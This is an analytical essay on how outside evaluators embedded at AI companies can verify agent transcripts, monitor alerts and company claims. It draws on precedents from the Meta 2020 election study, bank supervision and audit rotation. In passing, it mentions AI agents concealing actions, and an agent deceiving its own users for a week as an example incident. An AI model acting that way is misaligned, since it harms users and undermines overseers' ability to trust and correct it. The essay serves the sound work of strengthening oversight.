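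The simplest improvement is for the evaluator to draw the sample. If a proportion $p$ of a company's agent runs contain concealment, and the evaluator picks $n$ runs at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one such run is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 1% and $n$ at 300, this is about 95%. So an evaluator who reads 300 random transcripts and finds no concealment has decent evidence that it occurs in fewer than 1% of runs. If the host chooses the transcripts, an evaluator could read 3,000 and still have no basis for a claim about the rest.

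The calculation assumes that evaluators recognise concealment when they see it. If they spot only half the cases, the 95% falls to about 78%. Reading a small random sample carefully may therefore be more useful than a quick AI search through everything, unless the behaviour is very rare. A small sample will almost certainly miss something that happens once in 100,000 runs, so the evaluator has to search for it. It makes sense to do both and use the sample to estimate how much the search misses.

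To test its data, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the action in its transcripts that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of that activity. This was a much better basis for confidence than OpenAI's assurance alone would have been. However, the agents had also sent messages elsewhere, which the test couldn't detect because METR drew its sample from the board. METR thinks these were a small minority.

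A random sample has to be drawn from a complete list, and the host usually makes that list. Evaluators can check it against records the company keeps for other reasons. If the list contains 40,000 agent runs for a week but the computing bills imply 55,000, the host has to explain the other 15,000. There may be an innocent explanation, but a host that wanted to hide runs from this check would have to falsify its billing records too.

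Evaluators can also compare logs, documents and interviews. For example, a written procedure may require staff to review every serious alert within an hour. The logs show when someone opened each alert, and the person on duty can explain that they usually open alerts straight away and read them later. An evaluator with only one of these sources would get the wrong answer. In the summer inquiry, the team estimated when the agents acted and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

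Agreement between sources is weaker evidence when they have a common origin. OpenAI supplied everything the summer team compared, as well as the model that did most of the reading. A model from another developer would have made different mistakes. OpenAI would probably object to sending its transcripts to a competitor, but an evaluator could run an openly downloadable model on OpenAI's own machines. That model could read a random tenth of the transcripts to show where the two models disagree. Openly downloadable models are some months behind the best ones, but this matters less when they are used only to check another model's reading.

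### Asking without warning

A host can't prepare for a visit it doesn't expect. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments, timed by the evaluator, as one option for AI companies, though they mainly recommend continuous assessment. American nuclear plants must make sure their employees don't tell others that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to.

Unannounced inspections become less of a surprise if their timing is predictable. American nursing homes get them about once a year, so managers can guess roughly when the next is due. Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski (2019) found from payroll records that staffing rose before and during these inspections and fell afterwards. An inspector who counted the nurses on duty would have found more than usual. The payroll records were a better measure of usual staffing because they covered every day of the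 year.

Unannounced visits would be difficult to copy at AI companies as they are now. OpenAI vets every Transluce evaluator before they arrive, and a company that guards its models' weights won't admit people it hasn't vetted. But an embedded evaluator has already been vetted and works on site, so unannounced requests could replace unannounced visits. The evaluator could ask at nine in the morning for the previous night's alerts, sit in on a review meeting chosen that day, or trigger a harmless test alert that only one senior person at the host knows about and time the response.

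Some of these requests would annoy people, and a test alert could distract staff from a real one, so the agreement should limit how many the evaluator can make. Requests for old records avoid both problems. An evaluator who arrives in December can ask for a random week of records from the previous spring, before the company had promised anyone a visit. If the company has kept its logs intact, those records show how staff wrote messages and handled alerts when they didn't have an embedded evaluator in mind.

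## What the 2020 Facebook and Instagram election study showed

The closest precedent for embedded evaluation is a study of social media. During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, then named Facebook, let 17 outside academics work with its own researchers to study the live Facebook and Instagram feeds. The academics got better terms than some AI evaluators have today, and they did careful work. But Meta changed Facebook's feed halfway through the study, and one of the main papers does not mention the change.

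### The terms

Meta found its academics through Social Science One, an organisation that builds research partnerships between universities and companies. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*, the organisation's founders recommended Natalie Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University. The two invited fellow members, nearly all of whom accepted, so Stroud and Tucker chose their own team, but from a group Meta already knew.

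The academics proposed the questions and designs. Meta could reject a design only if it was illegal, endangered users' privacy or was infeasible, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), one of the project's papers, reports that the lead academic authors had the final say over the analysis and the text, that Meta could not block any result, and that the team publicly registered its analysis plan before the data became available.

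Meta paid for the study but not for the academics' time. Academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which lets them handle raw data about users. These academics refused because they wanted no financial tie, so they could not handle the raw data themselves, and Meta kept it. They checked the code and could watch over a shared screen while a Meta researcher ran it. An outside organisation, NORC at the University of Chicago, ran the surveys. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues) reports that NORC also matched participants to voting records, using names and addresses that the researchers never saw.

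The academics took no pay from Meta for this project, but some had other financial ties to the company. The disclosures for *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* list direct research funding from Meta for at least two of them, and company-paid travel, food or lodging for others. These ties aren't damning, but Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) mentioned only that the company hadn't paid the academics for this work, and credited them with "full operational and intellectual independence".

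### Replacing the ranked feed

Facebook normally ranks posts with an algorithm that tries to keep people on the site. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested what happened when users saw the newest posts first instead, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. They recruited American adults through invitations at the top of their feeds. The Columbia Journalism Review put the sample at more than 20,000 people on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram. The researchers randomly chose which participants moved to the chronological feed and which kept the ranked one. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020.

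The researchers tracked what people saw and did on the platforms and surveyed them about their politics. They wanted to know whether the chronological feed would reduce issue polarisation (how far apart people are on policy) and affective polarisation (how much they dislike the other side). They also measured political knowledge and participation, including voting.

People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook, the share of content they saw from untrustworthy sources was more than two-thirds higher than in the ranked feed, while their exposure to uncivil content was lower by almost half. Content from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%. Yet after three months the two groups did not differ significantly in polarisation, knowledge or participation.

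The researchers cautioned that three months may be too short to change anyone's politics. They also noted that people with the chronological feed saw posts their friends had found through ranked feeds, so the algorithm still indirectly affected what they saw.

Nyhan and colleagues ran a related experiment over the same three months. They cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for some of their 23,377 participants and found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes. These were large experiments on real users that outsiders could not have run without the company's help.

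### What the observer saw

Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, joined the project in June 2020 as its independent observer, or rapporteur. His job was to judge whether Meta had steered the academics towards work that made it look good. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings, comprising 350 online meetings and two days of meetings in person. He also conducted 41 interviews with the team and read emails, drafts, journal reviews and successive versions of the project's rules.

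In "Independence by permission", published in *Science* in 2023 alongside the first papers, Wagner judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not think the project should serve as a model. He explained why in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

The protections against interference with results worked. The two sides often disagreed about methods, and the academics made the final decisions. Meta's researchers freely offered advice on methods, which sometimes persuaded the academics. Under the original rules, Meta's executives were to see the results only a few weeks before publication. When the company wanted to release a statement by Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, before the papers came out, Stroud and Tucker objected and Meta held it back. The academics had their own press team and refused to meet Meta's. Clegg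 still overstated the findings once they were public, and *Science* objected to his interpretation, rightly in Wagner's view.

Meta had more influence over what the team studied and when. Some academics wanted to invent new versions of the feed that might reduce polarisation and that Facebook could then have adopted, but Meta wouldn't allow it. The academics could switch off or turn down an existing feature, so they could learn whether Meta's existing ranking did harm, but not whether a better kind was available.

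Meta also guided the order of the work. The project planned 17 papers, and the company's researchers recommended starting with the experiments on users' feeds, which they thought least likely to show large effects. Many of the first headlines therefore suggested that Facebook wasn't to blame for America's divisions. Wagner also saw an innocent explanation for the order, because experiments are quick to analyse and leading journals like them. The academics agreed to it, as most people would have. But the team could have started with a paper that described more fully how information moved through Facebook. Its lead author was an assistant professor who needed the paper for a tenure case.

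The hardest episode to interpret concerned network data, the records of who follows whom. One group of academics asked for them and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the group's paper, one of the academics said the data would have been nice to have, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have done it. Another team on the project was using a different kind of network data. Former employees had told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer more. The episode could be an example of that or a simple misunderstanding, and Wagner couldn't tell which, despite having more access than any other outsider.

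This should worry AI evaluators more than a veto would, because a veto leaves a record that they can report. If an evaluator asks a question that is slightly too narrow, the company can honestly answer "no", and there is no refusal to report.

### The emergency changes

Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that Guess and colleagues had not reported these measures, although the measures changed the ranked feed used as the experiment's baseline.

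Here is how such a change could alter the comparison:

1. In September and October, the comparison group gets Facebook's ordinary ranked feed.
2. In early November, Meta starts to demote posts from untrustworthy sources, so people with ranked feeds see fewer of them.
3. A demotion moves a post down the ranking. It should do little in a feed that shows posts by time, so the chronological group goes on seeing about as many as before.
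4. The gap between the groups widens, though nothing about chronological order has changed.
5. A reader takes the whole gap as the effect of Facebook's ordinary ranking.

Random assignment doesn't prevent this. It made the two groups similar, so the comparison was valid for the feeds as they were that autumn. The problem is external validity, because the result may not hold for the feed people had the year before or the year after.

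Guess and colleagues had found that untrustworthy sources made up a 40.9% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that these sources' share of all news views on Facebook fell by about 24% from 3 November and stayed lower until early March. They concluded that the temporary changes might account for a considerable part of the reported gap.

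We can work out roughly how much. Set the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed at 100, so that the ranked feed's share is $r = 59.1$. If the emergency changes cut that share by a fraction $d$ and were in force for a fraction $f$ of the experiment, the ordinary ranked feed would have had a share of

$$r_0 = \frac{r}{1 - fd}.$$

The experiment lasted 91 days, 51 of them from 3 November onwards.

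| Assumption | Ranked feed (chronological = 100) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency changes had no effect | 59.1 | 40.9% |
| 24% cut from 3 November | 68.3 | 31.7% |
| 24% cut throughout | 77.8 | 22.2% |

The middle row is closest to the actual dates, and there about three-quarters of the gap remains. So the ordinary algorithm probably did show people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed would have, though not by as much as the paper implied. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, a wave of false election stories could have affected the 24%, and Meta didn't keep every measure in force.

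*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the 63 measures, which appear in a leaked memo from the congressional committee on the January 6th attack. Jackson helped write the memo. One of the measures demoted posts containing keywords about voter fraud. Meta withdrew it on 30 November, over three weeks before the experiment ended, and restored it after the attack. Meta gave the committee the full list with dates, but the public has never seen it.

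The criticism weakens the findings on attitudes less. In the sister experiment, both groups kept ranked feeds, so the emergency changes affected both and should largely cancel out. The share of like-minded content in its comparison group also held steady throughout. But the finding that chronological order doesn't reduce polarisation applies only to a comparison with a ranked feed that Meta had partly cleaned up. Switching from the ordinary feed might or might not have had a larger effect.

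Guess and colleagues stood by their conclusions, replying that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time and had said in the paper that a different ranking system might give different results. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about the measures. *Science* published an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024), alongside the letter. But Holden Thorp, the journal's editor-in-chief, thought no correction was warranted, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

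Wagner's answer to Thorp was the most informative. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, he said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. If so, nobody hid the changes. Meta was trying to protect an election, and Bagchi and colleagues don't accuse it of making the changes to influence the study. There was just no process for getting information from the people changing the feed into the analysis. When a technical fault caused a smaller disturbance in the sister experiment on 2 and 3 November, Nyhan and colleagues did report it in the text and mark it on a chart. This was probably because the team was watching for problems with the experiment but not for changes to Facebook, such as the emergency measures.

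### Half the users missing

Social Science One had already learned how much can go wrong when outsiders can't check a company's data. In an early partnership, it and Facebook released a dataset that its founders, King and Persily, called one of the largest ever constructed in social science. The dataset held more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million web addresses shared on Facebook, including who had viewed, shared and liked them.

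Researchers had used the data for about two years before September 2021, when Alba (2021) reported in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* that the data covered only about half of Facebook's American users. The company had accidentally left out everyone whose political leanings it couldn't detect, which was a problem for research on politics and misinformation.

Fabio Giglietto, an outside researcher at Urbino University, found the error when he noticed that the dataset didn't match a public Facebook report on the platform's most widely viewed content, according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021).

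Another clue had appeared in a study that Allen, Mobius and colleagues published weeks before the announcement. They had estimated from Facebook's data that 10% of clicks went to fake news, but got 7% when they applied the same selection rules to web-browsing data from Nielsen, the audience-measurement company. The mismatch had raised questions about whether something like the difference between phones and desktop computers was responsible. In *Addendum to: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* (2022), they reran the study with the missing users restored, and Facebook's figure also came to 7%.

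The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, which is good evidence that it was an accident. An honest company can still supply data that is badly wrong, and in a direction nobody would think to suspect. Bagchi and colleagues drew their 24% from this same data series, so the best-known criticism of the study also depends on Meta's data. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* contrasts this dependence with research on medicine and tobacco, where academics can often generate their own data. AI evaluators who study how a company uses its models internally are in much the same position as the social media researchers.

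### An observer inside an AI developer

Wagner's work suggests that an observer is worth having and that the role takes fairly little time. His 500 hours of meetings come to about three hours a week over three years. An AI assessment moves faster, so a four-month pilot might need one observer for a day a week.

An observer should also be easier to admit than another evaluator. Wagner watched how people negotiated, which didn't require users' data. An observer at OpenAI or Anthropic would need to attend the meetings between host and evaluator and read their correspondence and drafts, but wouldn't need access to a model's weights or training records. The host would still want to vet the observer and agree on confidentiality. It shouldn't be able to dismiss the observer partway through the study, or delay the observer's report until after the press has covered the evaluator's.

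Neither the host nor the evaluator should fund the observer, because the observer has to judge both. A pooled fund could easily cover the cost. The observer should also not be hoping for an evaluation contract, which rules out many of the people best qualified to follow the technical discussion. A retired bank inspector or an academic from another field might be suitable, with some technical help.

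Transluce already plans to publish its requests to OpenAI and the company's answers. An observer could confirm that list and report what it can't include, such as a request an evaluator dropped after a discouraging conversation, or a schedule everyone agreed to because the host had proposed it.

But someone who observes meetings learns mainly about what people raise in them, and the researchers on the election study seldom raised the emergency changes. So the observer should also be free to interview former employees, who gave Wagner his best lead on what Meta's researchers might be leaving unsaid. The observer should also see a record of what the host changed while the evaluators were working.

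### A log of changes

Bagchi and colleagues noticed that the academics in the election study had to register their plans in advance, but Meta did not have to register changes to its algorithm. Registration makes this imbalance a little worse, because the company learns what outsiders will measure and when. An AI evaluator who declares a framework beforehand, as action researchers recommend, gives its host the same advantage. The declaration is still worth making, but the host should give something in return.

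A useful log would record each change that could affect the evaluation, when it started and stopped, which models or staff it covered, and why the host made it. The end date matters because an analyst who knew only that the keyword measure began around the election would assume it was in force for all of December.

At an AI developer, relevant changes include releasing new model versions, editing the standing instructions a model receives, and changing the tools and permissions its agents have, the score at which a monitor raises an alert, or the number of people who review alerts. Suppose an evaluator finds that staff responded to 90% of serious alerts within an hour in December, up from 60% in October. The company may have improved, or it may have raised the alert threshold so that staff had fewer alerts to answer, or borrowed ten engineers for the length of the visit. The evaluator can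 use the log of changes to tell which of these happened, and might not think to ask about them otherwise.

The log must not stop a host from acting in an emergency. A host should not leave a dangerous agent running to protect an experiment, just as Meta should not have let false election claims spread to protect a study. If evaluators know the date of the change, they can analyse the periods before and after it separately. With saved checkpoints, they can also test both versions of the model directly. Researchers cannot do the same for the Facebook study, because they cannot recreate the platform's users as they were in November 2020.

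Developers already track many changes to their software, so much of the log could come from those tracking systems. It should begin some months before the evaluator arrives, or it won't show what the host changed in preparation. Hosts will object to publishing the log, and the objection is partly justified, because a list of monitoring thresholds would help people evade them. The evaluator could hold the full log and publish only the dates and kinds of change that affect its conclusions. Meta's disclosure to Congress shows that a company can compile a list of changes when someone with authority asks.

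The evaluator would also need a way to catch omissions from the log, as Giglietto did by checking Facebook's dataset against its published report. It could run the same 200 tasks on the host's live system every week. If the system usually completes about half of them, a shift of more than 10 percentage points from one week to the next is unlikely to be chance, and the evaluator can look in the log for the cause. If the log has no entry for that week, the evaluator can ask the host what changed.

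## How a long stay can draw evaluators towards the host's view

An evaluator with complete records and a log of every change still has to want to ask about them. That is easy in the first week, when the company's practices still look odd. By the fourth month, the evaluator knows why someone raised an alert threshold, likes the engineer who did it, and may have come to think the decision was right. It may have been, but readers outside the company can't tell whether the evaluator came to that view because of the evidence or because of the people, and the evaluator may not know either.

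### Co-optation, formal and informal

*TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), by the sociologist Philip Selznick, is the classic account of how organisations absorb outsiders. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor region of the South. The agency needed local allies, so it ran its farm programme through the region's agricultural colleges. Selznick called this co-optation, which he defined as "absorbing new elements into the leadership or policy-determining structure of an organization" to head off a threat to its stability or existence.

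In formal co-optation, an organisation publicly gives outsiders a role because it needs to look legitimate. They share responsibility but little power, like the Tennessee farmers who joined the agency's local associations. In informal co-optation, the organisation quietly gives real influence to people who could harm it. The colleges had powerful friends, especially among better-off farmers, and the agency let the colleges shape its policy. It ended up siding with them against other federal farm agencies, and it abandoned its policy of keeping wide strips of land around its reservoirs in public ownership.

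Embedded evaluators are currently more exposed to formal co-optation than to informal co-optation. A company that needs public trust can give them desks and mention them in its announcements without giving them a say in any decision. Informal co-optation would become more likely if evaluators gained power. If a critical report could delay a product, the company would want to consult the evaluator before making important decisions, and the evaluator would then be assessing decisions they had helped to make. The outsiders absorbed by the Tennessee Valley Authority changed the agency a great deal, so co-opting evaluators could make a company safer while making their assessments less reliable.

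Dorothea Baur and Hans Peter Schmitz described a similar danger for campaign groups in *Corporations and NGOs* (2012). Companies want partners who will make them look responsible, while watchdogs press the groups to account for their spending. Baur and Schmitz argued that these two demands can together weaken a group's ability to change its partner's behaviour. They wanted groups to answer more to the people they exist to serve, even if this strained the partnership. Their argument, though not a measurement, also fits evaluators well. A donor who wants proof that embedding works may count every renewed engagement as a success, even one that the company renewed because the evaluator had stopped causing it trouble.

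Evaluators can drift towards the host's view without anyone planning it, because they like its staff, have learned to think as it does, or hope to work there.

### Friendship and gratitude

An embedded evaluator depends on small favours from the host's staff. An engineer might stay late to retrieve a file, or explain for the third time how a monitor works. A month later, the evaluator may have to write that the monitor is poor. Most people would find that harder than writing the same thing about a stranger's work.

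The best data on repeated contact come from factory audits. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories in 66 countries. Audit teams reported fewer violations when one of their members had audited the same factory before. Newcomers would also find fewer violations if a factory had improved since its last audit, so improvement alone doesn't explain the difference.

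The study wasn't an experiment, and it can't separate the effects of friendship from those of habit. For example, a returning auditor may skip the storeroom because it was fine last year. The researchers also found that better-trained and more experienced teams reported more violations, as did teams that weren't all male, so choosing the team well may matter as much as replacing it. Factory audits are also short, whereas an AI evaluator who stays for months has more time to make friends but also sees far more. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

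### Learning to think like the host

*Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987) describes Carol Cohn's year among American nuclear strategists. Cohn learned their technical language to argue with them, but found that it had no good way to express Cohn's original objections. The strategists took Cohn seriously only when Cohn used their terms, which were better suited to discussing the survival of weapons than the survival of people. This is one person's account, but it shows how the questions someone asks can change even when their opinions stay the same.

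An evaluator embedded in an AI company could easily take on the host's view by using its categories, even with no friends there and no wish for favours. Suppose the host counts an incident as serious only if an agent reaches a system outside the company. The evaluator has 500 incidents to sort and adopts the host's categories because the logs already use them. The evaluator's report is then accurate about the incidents the host counts as serious, but it mentions an agent that spent a week deceiving its own users only in an appendix.

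Bank supervision provides the closest evidence, because American regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report drew on interviews with about two dozen people, mostly from the New York Fed. They described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks and staff who were reluctant to contradict their managers. One said they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

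Three weeks is half the length of Transluce's pilot at OpenAI. The figure comes from only one person's remark, but if it is right, a rule that rotates people after several years takes effect much too late. It would also suggest that newcomers pick up the attitude more from their colleagues than from the bank, since few people form deep loyalties to a bank in three weeks.

Carmen Segarra's recordings support this reading. The New York Fed hired Segarra, a lawyer, in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs and dismissed her seven months later. By then she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, parts of which ProPublica and *This American Life* published in 2014. Segarra concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and her superiors pressed her to soften that view. The senior supervisor on site had called one transaction legal but shady. After a meeting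 about it, a colleague worried that tough questions might discourage Goldman from disclosing such things in future. After their summer at OpenAI, METR's investigators reported almost the same worry about AI developers.

The New York Fed rejected Segarra's allegations, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit. Journalists chose the extracts, which came from one examiner's recordings at one bank. Still, the examiners on the tapes didn't need to be corrupt to be drawn towards Goldman's view. They depended on Goldman for information, so keeping Goldman talking came to look like part of their job. AI evaluators depend on their hosts even more, because bank examiners can at least use the law if a bank won't share information.

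### Hoping for a job

The clearest evidence that a prospective job can sway an assessor comes from credit rating agencies, whose analysts often leave to work for companies they have rated. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia compared the departing analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies, both in the run-up to the move and earlier. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before leaving, but not those of the other companies they covered, so they probably hadn't just become more optimistic in general.

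Other research on these moves is more reassuring. Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that measures of a financial firm's risk fell soon after it hired a former regulator, which fits hiring for expertise better than repaying a favour. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) found that more American bank regulators moved to industry when enforcement was strict, which would be surprising if banks mainly rewarded leniency. Elisabeth Kempf (2020) found that Moody's analysts who later joined investment banks had been more accurate than their colleagues.

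These findings are compatible. People who hope for a job somewhere in an industry have a reason to show how good they are, but if they hope for a job at one company, they have a reason to please it. The two hopes are fairly easy to separate in banking, which has thousands of possible employers, but hard to separate in frontier AI. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so an evaluator who wants to work at one of them has probably assessed it already or soon will.

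People already move both ways between AI companies and evaluators. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI before starting it. Bak-Coleman gives two more recent examples. An economist left OpenAI for METR and is credited in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered OpenAI among other companies. And one of the evaluators on METR's October assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, according to Bak-Coleman, who links to that report's section on disclosures.

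The second example is more worrying because the evaluator was negotiating a job and so still had something to gain. A former employee may have friends at the company, and perhaps shares in it, but also knows where its records are and which of its claims to doubt. Negotiating a job gives an evaluator no comparable advantage. This doesn't mean METR's conclusions were wrong, and other people worked on that assessment. But a single evaluator can influence a report by describing one piece of ambiguous evidence slightly more favourably.

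### What closeness is good for

Health services have tried embedding researchers because outsiders kept producing studies nobody used. *Moving Improvement Research Closer to Practice* (Marshall et al., 2014) describes three such "researcher in residence" models. An anthropologist joined a hospital's executive team, mathematicians who study how to organise services worked with front-line staff, and a health services researcher worked across an organisation that combined several kinds of care. Marshall and colleagues thought embedded researchers could ask more useful questions and that staff were more likely to act on the answers. They also listed the possible loss of independence as an unanswered question.

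Cecilia Vindrola-Padros and colleagues (2017) reviewed the published accounts of embedded research in health care and credited closeness to the host with much the same benefits. But embedded researchers wrote many of those accounts themselves. A researcher who shares the host's view of a problem will also naturally produce findings that the host wants to use, so greater use is weak evidence that the findings are better.

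Still, a long stay leads to better questions, and AI evaluators should expect that benefit too. Charnock and colleagues point out that employees may tell someone on site about worries they haven't raised with management. People seldom confide in someone they have just met, so a rule against evaluators becoming friendly with anyone would protect their independence but deprive them of some of the best evidence they could get.

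### How long should one person stay?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has faced this problem since the late 1970s. It stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant and lets them stay at one site for up to seven years, which gives them time to learn how a very complicated plant works. The limit means inspectors know they will leave, and specialists from the commission's regional offices also carry out inspections there in the meantime.

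Auditing has better data on what happens when one person replaces another. China requires the partner in charge of a listed company's audit to step down after five years. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang used records that outsiders rarely see, which show the corrections auditors required before companies published their accounts. Corrections were more frequent in the departing partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the new partner's first year.

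The new partner's extra corrections are to be expected from someone new to the work. The departing partner already knew the work, but may have taken more care because someone else would soon read the files. An AI evaluation organization could get some of that added care with very little effort by naming each embedded evaluator's successor when the evaluator starts.

Replacing the whole organisation is riskier than rotating its people. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent accounts were more common in the first three years of an audit firm's relationship with a client, and found no sign that long relationships were worse. A new partner at the same firm inherits its files and can ask the previous partner questions, whereas a new firm starts without those files. Because so few organisations can evaluate frontier AI, rotating people within each one is also the only practical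 option today.

A simple model shows how the costs and benefits of a long stay might balance. Suppose that the share of problems an evaluator reports in month $t$ is

$$q(t) = \left(1 - e^{-t/3}\right)e^{-t/48}.$$

The first factor is the share evaluators know how to find, which reaches 63% after three months and 98% after a year. The second is their readiness to report what they find, which falls to 78% after a year and 61% after two. The table gives the average of $q$ over stays of different lengths.

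| Length of stay | Average share of problems reported |
|---|---|
| Six weeks | 21% |
| Four months | 42% |
| One year | 65% |
| Two years | 67% |
| Seven years | 44% |

I chose these rates for illustration, since nobody has measured them at an AI company.

The overall pattern matters more than the exact figures. Very short stays work badly because the evaluator is still learning, and very long ones because the evaluator has stopped objecting. Any length between one and two years works about equally well.

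On these assumptions, Transluce's six weeks and Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI are too short for familiarity to be the main worry. Those evaluators are more likely to know too little than to have grown too close to the host's staff. Familiarity is more of a concern for METR's standing team at Anthropic, particularly since Anthropic had already worked with METR on several reviews over the previous year.

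AI companies also change much faster than nuclear plants. If half of what an evaluator knew in spring is out of date by autumn, a veteran has less of an advantage over a newcomer, so the limit on an evaluator's stay should be well below seven years. METR's team at Anthropic has six people. If METR replaced one of them every three months, each would stay for 18 months, and there would always be someone who had been there for over a year. METR would need four new people a year to do this.

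The hard part of rotation is finding four people a year. METR could move staff between its teams at Anthropic and OpenAI, but each company would worry about the knowledge they took to the other. Charnock and colleagues accept that rotation works only if evaluators have enough capacity, and they suggest review by outside colleagues where they don't.

### Cooling-off periods and disclosure

A cooling-off period makes it harder for a host to reward an evaluator with a job. American law bars certain senior bank examiners, for one year, from taking paid work with a bank they have examined. Senior audit staff must also wait a year before taking a top financial post at a client.

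Charnock and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods that bar evaluators from joining the host's competitors, to protect the host's secrets, and from joining the host itself, to protect the public from a lenient report. Hosts have an obvious interest in the first ban but little in the second, so anyone reading an agreement should check which it contains. OpenAI's protocols for its November pilots include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI can also screen the embedded staff for conflicts of interest. OpenAI will look hard for ties to Anthropic or Google, but it has less reason to object to an evaluator who is too friendly with OpenAI, so the evaluator's own organisation has to screen for that.

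Anthropic's conditions on equity and dependence are sensible, but an evaluator could meet all of them on the day before accepting a job there.

A one-year wait is also weaker than it sounds. If a job at the host would pay an evaluator an extra $500,000 a year for the next five years, the wait cuts the gain from $2.5 million to $2 million. It may mainly affect the company, which can't easily keep an unspoken promise of a job for a year and may need different skills by then. A wait imposed by contract may also be unenforceable in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, because the state voids most contracts that stop people from taking a job. The rule for bank examiners avoids this problem because it is a federal statute.

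Two other rules would burden evaluators less and don't depend on anyone giving up a job. American auditors who start discussing employment with a client have to tell their firm and leave that client's audit until the talks are over. And since 2010, rating agencies have had to review an analyst's rating of a company if the analyst leaves to work there within a year of rating it, and revise the rating if a conflict of interest influenced it. An AI evaluator could promise the same. When someone joined the host, a colleague would reread their part of the last report and publish any correction.

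Disclosure also needs to cover past ties. Bak-Coleman points out that the employment question in AEF-1 covers only staff who "simultaneously work for" the company or its direct competitors, so someone who left last month can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Four years may be too long for a field in which almost everyone has worked with almost everyone else, but evaluators could easily disclose that much and let readers judge.

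Excluding everyone with a past connection would leave too few people to do the work, as Charnock and colleagues also conclude. Bak-Coleman cites a better model from American cardiology, where the panels that write treatment guidelines let members with relevant industry ties join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. Similarly, an evaluator who used to work at OpenAI could help find the evidence there and leave the conclusions to others.

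### Colleagues who stay outside

Rotation and cooling-off periods do little to correct the view of an evaluator who has adopted the host's categories. Someone who hasn't adopted them needs to check that evaluator's work. Charnock and colleagues suggest that staff of the evaluation organisation who aren't embedded should periodically review the findings.

This works only if the reviewer sees the evidence. If confidentiality rules keep the transcripts in the host's building and the reviewer gets only a draft report, they can check its logic but will adopt its categories. The host could instead clear one extra person to come in for a week each quarter, which adds about 1% to the working time of a team of six. The reviewer should read a sample of the raw incidents before reading the team's account of them, and sort the incidents without using the host's labels.

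Embedded evaluators can help by writing down their first impressions. After two weeks, for example, an evaluator might send the outside reviewer a list of ten things that seem wrong. Four months later, the evaluator may have confirmed three, found good explanations for four and forgotten the other three. The reviewer can then ask about the forgotten ones. Some will have been a newcomer's mistakes, but a written list is about the only way to catch concerns that faded before anyone answered them.

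Seeing other companies also helps. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR assessed risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same month and sent all four a detailed questionnaire. Someone who has just read how three companies review their alerts is less likely to accept the fourth company's habits as normal. A colleague who works across several hosts can provide that comparison to an evaluator who has lost it after a year in one office.

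### Friendships that came first

Many evaluators already know people at the host company when they arrive, and none of these safeguards accounts for that. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have social ties to AI companies. Gyges observes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Rotating evaluators won't help if the replacement belongs to the same social circle.

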